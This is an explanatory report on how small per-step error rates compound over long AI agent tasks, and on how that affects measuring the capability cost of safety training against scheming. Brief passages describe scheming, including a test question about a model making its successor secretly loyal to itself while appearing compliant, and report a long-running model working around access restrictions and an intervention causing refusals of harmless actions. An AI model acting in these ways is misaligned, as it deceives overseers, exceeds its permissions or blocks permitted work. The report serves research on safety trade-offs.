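# How small losses of per-step reliability add up on long AI agent tasks, and what they imply for the cost of safety training

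## Training restrictions, AI agents and the cost in question

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking one action after another, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message, until it finishes or runs out of time. Developers now build agents that repair software, research questions on the web and handle customers' refunds. Longer tasks can take hundreds of actions, so even a small error rate can make many of them fail. If an agent makes an average of one mistake per thousand actions, and any mistake makes the task fail, it will complete a ten-action task 99% of the time but a seven-hundred-action task only about half the time.

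This arithmetic matters for AI safety because some proposals would change how developers train their models, in ways that may make the models slightly less reliable at each action. Such a loss could go unnoticed on a short test and still prevent an agent from finishing a large share of the long tasks it could otherwise complete. A developer deciding whether to adopt the proposal would then underestimate the loss.

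### Agents, steps and trajectories

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The brief's working description is a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. In practice, that means a model, a set of tools, and a loop that connects them.

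An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and requests a tool, for example to read a file. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the record of the work so far. The model then reads the longer record and makes its next request. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, the basic loop runs until the model stops requesting tools, and nothing guarantees that it will stop, so builders add limits on turns, money or time.

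Engineers call the program around the model the harness, or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stresses that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The harness matters a good deal on long tasks. According to Florida Atlantic University, it controls, among other things, whether a failed tool returns a useful error message or nothing at all, and what to discard once the record exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. Two agents built on the same model can therefore fail at different rates, so testers have to keep the harness the same to learn what a change in training did to the model.

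A step is one action or decision by an agent, such as a tool call, an edit or a calculation, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. Anthropic gives the example of a coding agent fixing a security hole in how a login page handles empty passwords. The agent reads the login code, changes it and runs the tests, which takes three steps if the tests pass the first time and more if they fail.

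The per-step error rate is the probability that a given step goes wrong, and step accuracy is one minus that rate. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Counting every edited line as a step, for example, gives more steps and a lower error rate per step, but doesn't change the chance of completing the whole task. A per-step figure therefore means little without a definition of a step.

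A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading each one. The rule may apply to the trajectory, the final result, or both, and the trajectory may not match the result. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

Most benchmarks report a single number, the share of tasks that an agent completed in one run of each. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises several well-known agent benchmarks for reporting only this number, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A stricter measure is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it to test agents that serve simulated retail and airline customers, a job in which succeeding once in several tries is not much use.

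An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three tries (pass^3) and about a 6% chance of succeeding on all of ten (pass^10). Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is above 99.9%, so the choice of measure can make the same agent look nearly perfect or nearly useless. Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in pass^3. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks in a benchmark and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is again 75%, but its pass^3 averaged over the tasks is 56%.

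### Scheming and the training choices meant to prevent it

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. Training rewards behaviour rather than setting a model's aims directly, so a model with other aims could earn the same reward as one that shared its developers' aims, by behaving well for as long as this served its purposes. The two would look the same during training and differ only later, in situations where pretending no longer helped. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question that illustrates scheming, in which a model has to design its own successor. It can build in the goals that its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values while making it look compliant to evaluators.

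Agents often misbehave without scheming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that worked around restrictions on what it could access. In one case the model told the user in its comments that it was doing so, which a scheming model would have hidden.

Because a schemer would pass ordinary tests, some researchers would rather change training so that scheming is less likely to arise. Developers commonly train agents with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole trajectory according to its final result. Any route to a good result earns the reward, including routes that no one would approve of, and these researchers fear that this teaches models to plan around the final score. One proposed alternative is process-based supervision, which would reward each step according to a judgment of that step.

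Developers could also shorten training episodes, the stretches of work over which a model collects reward. The idea is that training doesn't reward a plan that pays off only after the episode ends. Or they could train against deception directly by penalising deceptive answers and rewarding honest ones.

All of these are safety interventions, meaning changes developers make to training so that a model behaves more safely. Step-level rewards and short episodes are also training restrictions, because a developer who adopts them gives up or limits an otherwise useful method. A model trained only on short episodes may handle long tasks worse, and a model that learns from a judge of its steps may learn only what the judge can recognise as good.

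Training against deception does not take any method away from an agent, but it too could disturb the agent's other skills. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the damage from safety training to interference inside the model, where the adjustments that make it safer overlap with directions in its parameters that support general abilities. Poorly chosen data and badly set thresholds for refusing requests can also contribute.

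### Capability cost and the "alignment tax"

Capability cost, more commonly called alignment tax, is the ability a model loses because of a safety intervention. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, crediting the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities).

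In the talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) separates how competent a system is from whether it is trying to do what people want. The alignment tax links the two, since it is what people give up by insisting on a system with the right intentions.

Writers disagree about what the *alignment tax* includes. The definition in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety discussion takes place, includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Sun and colleagues define the tax more narrowly, as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Capability cost is similarly narrow, covering only ability. It is negative when a safety intervention leaves a model more able than before.

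The size of the cost strongly influences whether anyone adopts the intervention. The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all its performance and is useless. Real interventions fall between these extremes, so a developer that accepts a training restriction loses some performance. If its rivals don't accept the restriction, its customers can switch to them.

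According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano distinguishes two ways to respond to the tax. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate, or they can reduce it with better methods. Both approaches require measuring the tax, because developers will want to know what they are agreeing to give up, and nobody can otherwise tell whether a new method has lowered it.

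Researchers often quote that figure in benchmark points. Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch and, for some of them, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text. On questions that matched the topics of those documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Average performance across seven common benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points, which Tice and colleagues describe as a minimal safety tax. That may well be right, but we can't tell from a four-point drop how much worse the same training would make an agent at a task of several hundred steps. The drop might come from lost knowledge that the agent would never need, or from a general increase in careless errors that would affect everything it did.

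### The argument in three claims

The case for pricing safety interventions differently comes down to this:

1. Errors compound with length. If one bad step can ruin a task, the chance of finishing falls with every step that the task requires.
2. Short benchmarks therefore miss small losses of reliability.
3. The length of task that an agent can complete is a better unit for capability cost than a score on short tasks.

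An agent that makes one fatal mistake per thousand steps succeeds on 99% of ten-step tasks and about 50% of 700-step tasks. An agent that makes two succeeds on 98% and about 25%, respectively. If a safety intervention had turned the first agent into the second, tests would show the success rate falling by one percentage point on the short tasks and by about half on the long ones.

A one-point loss is hard to detect. On a benchmark of fifty tasks, it amounts to half a task, far less than the variation expected from chance. Anthropic recommends that teams start with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder test sets to reveal smaller effects. It also recommends regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do and should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. These tests are useful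 for catching something that has broken outright, but much less useful for distinguishing an error rate of one in a thousand from two in a thousand, unless the tasks are long or there are very many runs.

Some faults hardly show until a run gets long. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed some of its long-running model's unwanted behaviour. Most of the problems it describes are bad conduct rather than lost ability, so they are only indirect evidence about capability cost. OpenAI concluded that tests should reflect the length of trajectories in real use, which applies to measuring lost ability as well.

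The idea of using task length as the unit comes mainly from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks. It argues that once step accuracy is high, small improvements greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, and that this length may be a more faithful guide to economic value. By the same reasoning, small losses of accuracy greatly reduce the length of task a model can complete.

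Steps are hard to compare across different kinds of work, so much of the discussion uses human working time instead. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, introduced the measure. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

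None of the three claims is safe to assume, so the following sections test each one. Compounding is weaker if agents notice and fix their mistakes, and stronger if one mistake leads to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that real models do not keep a constant step accuracy over a long task and may correct their errors. Whether a short benchmark misses a loss depends on the size of the loss and how many runs a developer can do. Task length is a useful unit only if researchers can measure it precisely enough to detect these losses, and long tasks are slow and expensive to run.

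The arithmetic also doesn't show whether safety training reduces capability at all. If an intervention cut fatal mistakes from two per thousand steps to one, the agent would complete twice as many of the seven-hundred-step tasks, and the intervention would have improved its capability.

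## How a small loss per step grows with the length of a task

The success rates above for ten-step and seven-hundred-step tasks all come from one rule of probability. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect any other. Its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and its chance of getting n steps right is p^n. If one wrong step ruins the task, p^n is also its chance of completing the task. Engineers use the same rule for a machine that fails if any one of its parts fails.

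In the earlier example, the agent's fatal errors rise from one to two per thousand steps after a safety intervention, so its step accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.8% | Loss in percentage points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 | 10% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 36.8% | 23.9 | 39% |
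| 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 23.3 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 11.7 | 87% |

On 500-step tasks, the success rate falls from 61% to 37%. The share of successes lost keeps growing with task length, but the loss in percentage points peaks at 25, on tasks of about 693 steps, and then shrinks because even the original agent usually fails. A benchmark can therefore fail to show the loss if it is either too easy or too hard for both versions of the agent.

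Many agent benchmarks have tasks short enough to fall near the top of this table. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) reports results on three benchmarks that it describes as long-horizon, whose tasks average about 3.2, 6.4 and 13.5 tool calls. Even at 13.5 calls, the loss in the example is only 1.3 points. Tasks are much longer in *WeaveBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through both its graphical interface and command line. The best attempt at each task took a median of 76 tool calls, and the longest took 471. With the same drop in step accuracy, the loss would be about 7 points at 76 calls and 23 points at 471.

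Real work varies at least as widely. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, analysed coding sessions and found that the median session had 13 steps that the agent took without new input from the user, while the longest 1% had more than a thousand. Users came back to an average session about ten times, so a long session is not always one long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. For that 68%, the example's loss would be a percentage point or less before each intervention. Compounding matters mainly for the longer tasks that developers would like agents to do alone.

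### The step horizon

The step horizon is the number of steps an agent can complete without failure at a stated success rate. To find it, set p^n equal to the required success rate s and solve for n. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

step horizon = ln(s) / ln(p).

This is Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to minus the per-step error rate, so the step horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate. In the example it falls from 693 steps to 346. (The paper rounds up to the next whole step, which gives 347 for the second figure.)

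*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a proof that, with an error rate of ε, the chance of completing n steps is never more than e^(−εn). This limit is also a close approximation when the error rate is small. For example, the chance of completing 500 steps at an error rate of 0.1% is 60.64% by the exact formula and 60.65% by the approximation. The quantity εn is the average number of errors an agent would make over n steps if it continued after each error. The chance of success therefore depends on the expected number of errors over the whole task, and the 50% step horizon is the length at which that number reaches 0.693.

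The formula was already well known in AI from a more pessimistic argument by the researcher Yann LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* credits a 2023 talk by LeCun, and the same argument appears in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture. The argument concerns tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model writes one after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1−e)^n. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are "doomed", and that nobody can fix the problem without a major redesign. He doesn't mention on the Harvard slide that the formula requires independent errors, but he does in his slides for a seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

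LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. For any fixed error rate, the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero as answers get longer, but the length at which this starts to matter depends on the error rate. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about every 700 at 0.1%.

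*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025), a reply to LeCun, points out that language models routinely write coherent texts of thousands of tokens. To write 5,000 tokens without a fatal error half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 0.014% per token. Either models are that accurate or most wrong tokens do little harm. The paper argues mainly that most tokens are easy to predict from context, so models almost never get them wrong, and adds that an error in one of these tokens would do little harm. In their account, only about 5–10% of tokens are "key tokens", where the model makes a decision that matters, and these carry nearly all the risk. They replace LeCun's formula with one that has two error rates, one for the key tokens and a much lower one for the rest.

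If every token carried a 1% chance of a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 0.004% of the time. If only 50 of those tokens carried that risk and the rest carried none, it would be right about 61% of the time. So n in p^n should be the number of chances to make a fatal error. Steps are a better unit than tokens because each step is something like a decision, but mistakes do far more harm at some steps than at others. An agent that reads the wrong file usually loses only a little time, but deleting that file may end the task.

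### Why the change in the error rate sets the price

In the example, losing 0.1 percentage points of step accuracy halves the step horizon. The same loss does far more damage when the agent is more reliable.

| Step accuracy | Increase in the error rate | 50% step horizon | Change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% to 89.9% | 1% | 6.6 to 6.5 | −1% |
| 99.0% to 98.9% | 10% | 69 to 63 | −9% |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 100% | 693 to 346 | −50% |
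| 99.99% to 99.89% | 1,000% | 6,931 to 630 | −91% |

Since the horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, multiplying the error rate by some factor divides the horizon by the same factor. If errors become 10% more frequent, the horizon shrinks by about 9%, whether the agent started at 99% or 99.99% per-step reliability. The same holds for any required success rate s, because ln(s) stays constant. For example, an agent that falls from 99.9% to 99.8% loses half of its 80% step horizon, which drops from 223 steps to 111.

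A report that an intervention lowered step accuracy by 0.1 points is therefore of little use without the agent's starting accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives that, for a very small change in step accuracy p, the horizon changes by about 0.693 × the change / (1−p)² steps. The same small drop in accuracy thus removes about a hundred times as many steps at 99.9% as at 99.0%. The formula works only when the change is small compared with the error rate. For the fall from 99.9% to 99.8%, it would predict the loss of all 693 steps, about twice the true loss.

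The engineering work needed to reduce errors is another reason to think about them in relative terms. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", the observation that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly the same engineering work. If that is right, doubling the error rate undoes about 30% of the work that went into one nine, and raising it by 10% undoes about 4%. Karpathy's observation is a rule of thumb, so these figures are rough at best.

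*The Novelty Bottleneck* also uses the step-horizon formula to calculate how often a person has to check an agent's work. If each stretch between checks must succeed at least 90% of the time, the person could wait 105 steps at a per-step accuracy of 99.9%, but only 52 at 99.8%. A developer could therefore make up for the lost reliability by having the work checked about twice as often.

The formula doesn't show how a safety intervention would change the error rate as models improve. If the intervention makes an agent's ordinary mistakes 10% more common, it shortens every generation's horizon by 9%. If it instead adds a new kind of mistake, such as refusing a harmless action, once every thousand steps, it would barely shorten a weak agent's horizon. But even an agent that made no other mistakes would have a step horizon of only about 693, so the intervention would remove a larger share of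 the horizon as the agent's other mistakes became rarer. Both interventions could have the same effect on today's models, so anyone forecasting the loss for future models needs to know which kind they have.

### A constant hazard per minute of human work

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a version of the same model that measures task length in minutes of skilled human work, the unit of METR's time horizons, rather than in steps.

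Ord borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard is the rate of failure at a given point in a task, among attempts that have made it that far. In Ord's model the hazard is constant, so each minute of human work carries the same risk however much of the task the agent has already done. If the hazard is h per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−ht), the continuous counterpart of p^n.

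An agent's chance of success falls with task length in the same way that radioactive atoms decay, so each agent has a half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent might therefore be able to do a day's work but not two days' work, although the second may be just the first done twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

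In Ord's example, the chance of completing all of an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks.

The model also predicts that the 80% time horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. An agent that has to succeed 80% of the time should therefore be able to do tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The horizon falls to about a seventh of the 50% figure at a success rate of 90%, a seventieth at 99% and a seven-hundredth at 99.9%.

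If each step in the earlier example corresponds to one minute of human work, the agent's 50% time horizon falls from about 11.6 hours to 5.8. Its 80% horizon falls from 3.7 hours to 1.9, and its 99% horizon from ten minutes to five.

Ord compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in those results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about 0.25 rather than the 0.322 the model predicts, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. Across the agents Ord plotted, the exponential curve fitted roughly as well as METR's, better for some and worse for others. It has one adjustable number, while METR's has two. METR had also found that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling about every seven months, as they would if the hazard was halving in that time.

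Ord acknowledged that this evidence was suggestive and not a formal test. We can't infer much about the shape of a whole curve from one ratio for one agent. In a February 2026 update, Ord accepts Gus Hamilton's later analysis that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

How much a safety intervention shortens an agent's time horizons depends partly on the shape of the hazard curve. With a constant hazard, doubling the hazard halves every time horizon, just as doubling the error rate halves the step horizon. This proportionality does not hold for every curve, although Ord argues that it does as long as the hazard changes by the same factor at every point. An agent reaches its 50% horizon when its cumulative hazard, the total up to that point in the task, reaches 0.693. Suppose the hazard declines so that the cumulative hazard grows with the square root of the task's length. If an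 intervention then doubles the hazard at every point, the agent reaches 0.693 at a quarter of the original length, not half. With a rising hazard, the horizon would shrink by less than half. So if the hazard does decline, a given percentage increase in errors shortens the horizon more than it would under a constant hazard.

### What the model takes for granted

Wang and colleagues call the product p^n "only a baseline". It is exact if p at each step is the chance of getting that step right given that the agent got all the earlier ones right. Researchers more often measure average accuracy over all steps, which can give a very different answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if a single coin flip decides both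 steps, the true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

Lin and colleagues also describe a definition under which the multiplication always works, provided that each step's chance is conditional on the earlier ones. A step counts as right if the agent can still complete the task after it, so mistakes the agent could still repair don't count as errors. But nobody can directly observe whether a step is right in this sense while the agent is working, and estimating it is about as hard as predicting whether the whole attempt will succeed.

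The simple calculations in this section rest on these assumptions:

1. Every error ruins the task. If agents repair some of their errors, only the others count towards the error rate, and an intervention could do its damage by making repairs rarer.
2. An error at one step does not make errors at later steps more likely. The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* give reason to doubt this.
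3. The error rate, or the hazard, stays the same from the beginning of a task to the end, and is the same for every task of a given kind.
4. The number of chances to fail grows in proportion to the length of the task. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key decisions in a text grows more slowly than its length, or even stops growing, in which case reliability would level off. They propose this for tokens and have not measured it for agents.
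5. An agent takes only the steps that the task requires. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A less accurate agent may therefore also take more steps, which would give it more chances to fail.
6. For the continuous version, a minute of human work carries the same risk for the agent whatever the work is. People find some tasks quick that agents can't do at all, and agents can do others quickly that would take people a very long time.
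7. A safety intervention raises the error rate by the same factor on short tasks and long ones. If it mainly affects something that only long tasks need, such as remembering an instruction from hundreds of steps earlier, no number of short tests will reveal the cost.

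## Recovery from errors, and errors that cause more errors

In the agents that researchers have studied, not every error is fatal, and some steps are more reliable than others. The formula p^n accounts for neither fact. A safety intervention could change how often an agent repairs its errors, or how often one error leads to another, without changing its accuracy on a single step.

### Recovery and the fatal error rate

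Suppose an agent makes errors at a rate of e per step and has a recovery rate of r, meaning that it notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they ruin the task. An error is fatal only if the agent fails to repair it, so

fatal error rate ≈ e × (1 − r).

The step horizon then depends on this rate rather than on e alone. At a 50% success rate, the horizon is about 0.693 / (e × (1 − r)).

| Error rate | Recovery rate | Fatal errors per 1,000 steps | 50% step horizon |
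|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 69 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 138 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 | 346 |
| 1% | 90% | 1 | 693 |
| 2% | 90% | 2 | 346 |

If an intervention lowers an agent's recovery rate from 90% to 80%, its horizon halves, even though its step accuracy stays at 99%. Doubling its error rate from 1% to 2% would have the same effect. An intervention that weakens an agent's self-checking can therefore shorten its horizon as much as one that causes more errors, and a developer who compares only step accuracy before and after will miss the loss.

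How much the horizon shortens depends on how much the share of unrepaired errors grows proportionally. A fall in recovery from 90% to 80% doubles that share, but a fall from 50% to 40% raises it by only a fifth and shortens the horizon from 138 steps to 115. The same drop in recovery therefore does the most harm to agents that are very good at catching their mistakes. A training restriction could cause such a drop. For example, a model trained only on short episodes would get little practice at finding mistakes it made a hundred steps earlier.

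The formula ignores the time that repairs take. Wang and colleagues describe a slightly more detailed model, with made-up numbers, in which a working agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. Until the agent repairs the error, each further step carries a 5% chance that the error ruins the task for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step. In the second case the agent repairs five out of six errors, so the simple formula gives a fatal error rate of 0.5% per step and a nearly identical 61% chance of surviving 100 steps.

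### How often agents recover

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, covering 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and from 32.8% on web tasks. Recoveries usually took two or three steps, though the longest took 78.

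Recovery rates varied a good deal between models. On OSWorld tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%, so the unrepaired share fell from 56% to 36%. By the formula, this drop would make the newer model's step horizon 58% longer if both models made errors equally often.

Other studies found lower rates. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, recovered from about 19% of its incorrect steps on two tool-use benchmarks. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), two web agents recovered from 36% and 31% of their departures from the route a person had taken, though not every departure is a mistake.

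All of these rates are well below the 90% in the example. If an agent recovers from 66% of its errors, a ten-point drop in that rate would shorten its horizon by about 23%, compared with half in the example. The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, which probably recover more often and so would lose a larger share of their horizon from the same drop.

These measured recovery rates differ slightly from the r in the formula, because an unrepaired error is not always fatal. Duan and colleagues found that when agents made errors, they completed 20.6% of tasks if they repaired none of them, 18.0% if they repaired some, and 60.0% if they repaired all. Partial recovery was no better than none, which fits the assumption that one unrepaired error usually ruins a task. The comparison doesn't prove that recovery causes success, since easy tasks may also have errors that are easy to repair.

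Agents may have little time to recover from an error. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents across seven models and three harnesses. Human annotators reviewed each failed run and marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which they saw no real recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and had passed the point where it could still recover by about step 12. The first visible sign came at around step 16, typically too late for the agent to recover.

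If every step had the same 10% chance of a decisive error, about half of all runs would also contain one by step 7, so such early errors don't show that the first steps of a task are the most dangerous.

Agents also ignore evidence of errors. Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. But it suggests that they often fail to recover because they don't use information they already have, and training could plausibly make this better or worse.

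### The running-sum experiments

In 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether models stay equally accurate at each step as a task goes on, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every step, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Step accuracy was the share of steps at which the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct.

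In tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 models, all but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per step, that chance would not fall below 50% until step 69. For it to fall that low by step 15, a constant accuracy would have to be about 95% or lower. The models instead started near 100% and became less accurate as the task went on.

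The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task. They struggled when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

The decline had two possible explanations. A longer record might have made the task harder whatever it contained, or the models' earlier mistakes in the record might have made further mistakes more likely. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at step 100.

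Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when it can see its own earlier ones. Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, differences in difficulty between runs can't explain this result. They suggest that it happens because language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, so after a record full of wrong answers, a model may predict another one.

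Larger models stayed accurate over more steps. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at step 100 when the record of earlier steps contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in that record rose.

Qwen3 models showed almost no self-conditioning in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning. At step 100, the models were about equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains models to complete the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. Another is that the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier steps, so the models reasoned about each step afresh. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove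 self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because they also made mistakes when checking.

The researchers also measured how many of these steps a thinking model could complete in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six. By the step-horizon formula, GPT-5's result implies about one fatal error in every 10,000 steps. The models could check their sums as they went along, so this rate excludes any errors they caught and corrected.

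### How far self-conditioning extends

Adding numbers is much simpler than repairing software, and in real work there may be several correct ways to proceed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* includes a rough check of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. The researchers judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures involved something like self-conditioning, for instance when an agent kept repeating a mistake. These judgments are based on descriptions of the failures, so they can't establish the cause.

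Later experiments support part of the result. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes tests that varied the correctness and length of earlier text separately, and each affected the accuracy of what followed. How much accuracy declines also depends on the work in each step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep a simple counter reliably over a long run if they wrote it down and read it back each time. Each step of that task only adds one, which is easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

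*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) showed six small models a failed tool call along with its error message. The models then repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% before they had seen it fail. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the record, regardless of the content of the error message. The information an agent needs to recover from an error can therefore also prompt it to repeat the error.

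Thinking may not solve the problem in general. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can cause newer models to make mistakes, even on problems where they were initially confident. The models include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the thinking models in the 2025 step counts. A wrong answer to the same question may be harder to ignore than an old total in a sum.

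A safety intervention could also do damage by increasing the number of further errors that each error causes. Suppose each error causes m further errors on average, where m is less than 1. One original error then leads to 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), errors in total. That is 1.25 errors at m = 0.2 and 2.5 at m = 0.6, so an intervention that raised m from 0.2 to 0.6 would double the number of errors in a long run, even though the agent would be no less accurate when starting from a clean record, as it does in most short tests.

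### Agents on longer tasks

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for this kind of dependence in runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls. Each of 22 models had tried 108 tasks three times. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so differences in ability or difficulty could not explain the results. A tool call counted as off-path if it used a tool that most successful runs did not use. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, more than double the usual rate.

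Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. That is plausible, but an agent that had chosen an unusual approach would also make several off-path calls in a row, without the first causing the others. The injected-error test is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the errors.

Lee also found that successful and failed runs used similar tools for the first half of the task. This can be true even when the decisive error comes early, as in the coding study, because an agent can misunderstand a file at step 7 and go on using the usual tools for a long time.

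*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested how success changes with task length. Ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks, divided equally into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% on the second group, 50.5% on the third and 52.1% on the longest.

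Scores fell much more with task length in some types of work than in others. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 in the group of shortest tasks to 0.44 in the group of longest tasks, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that would take a person most of an hour needed only four to eight tool calls.

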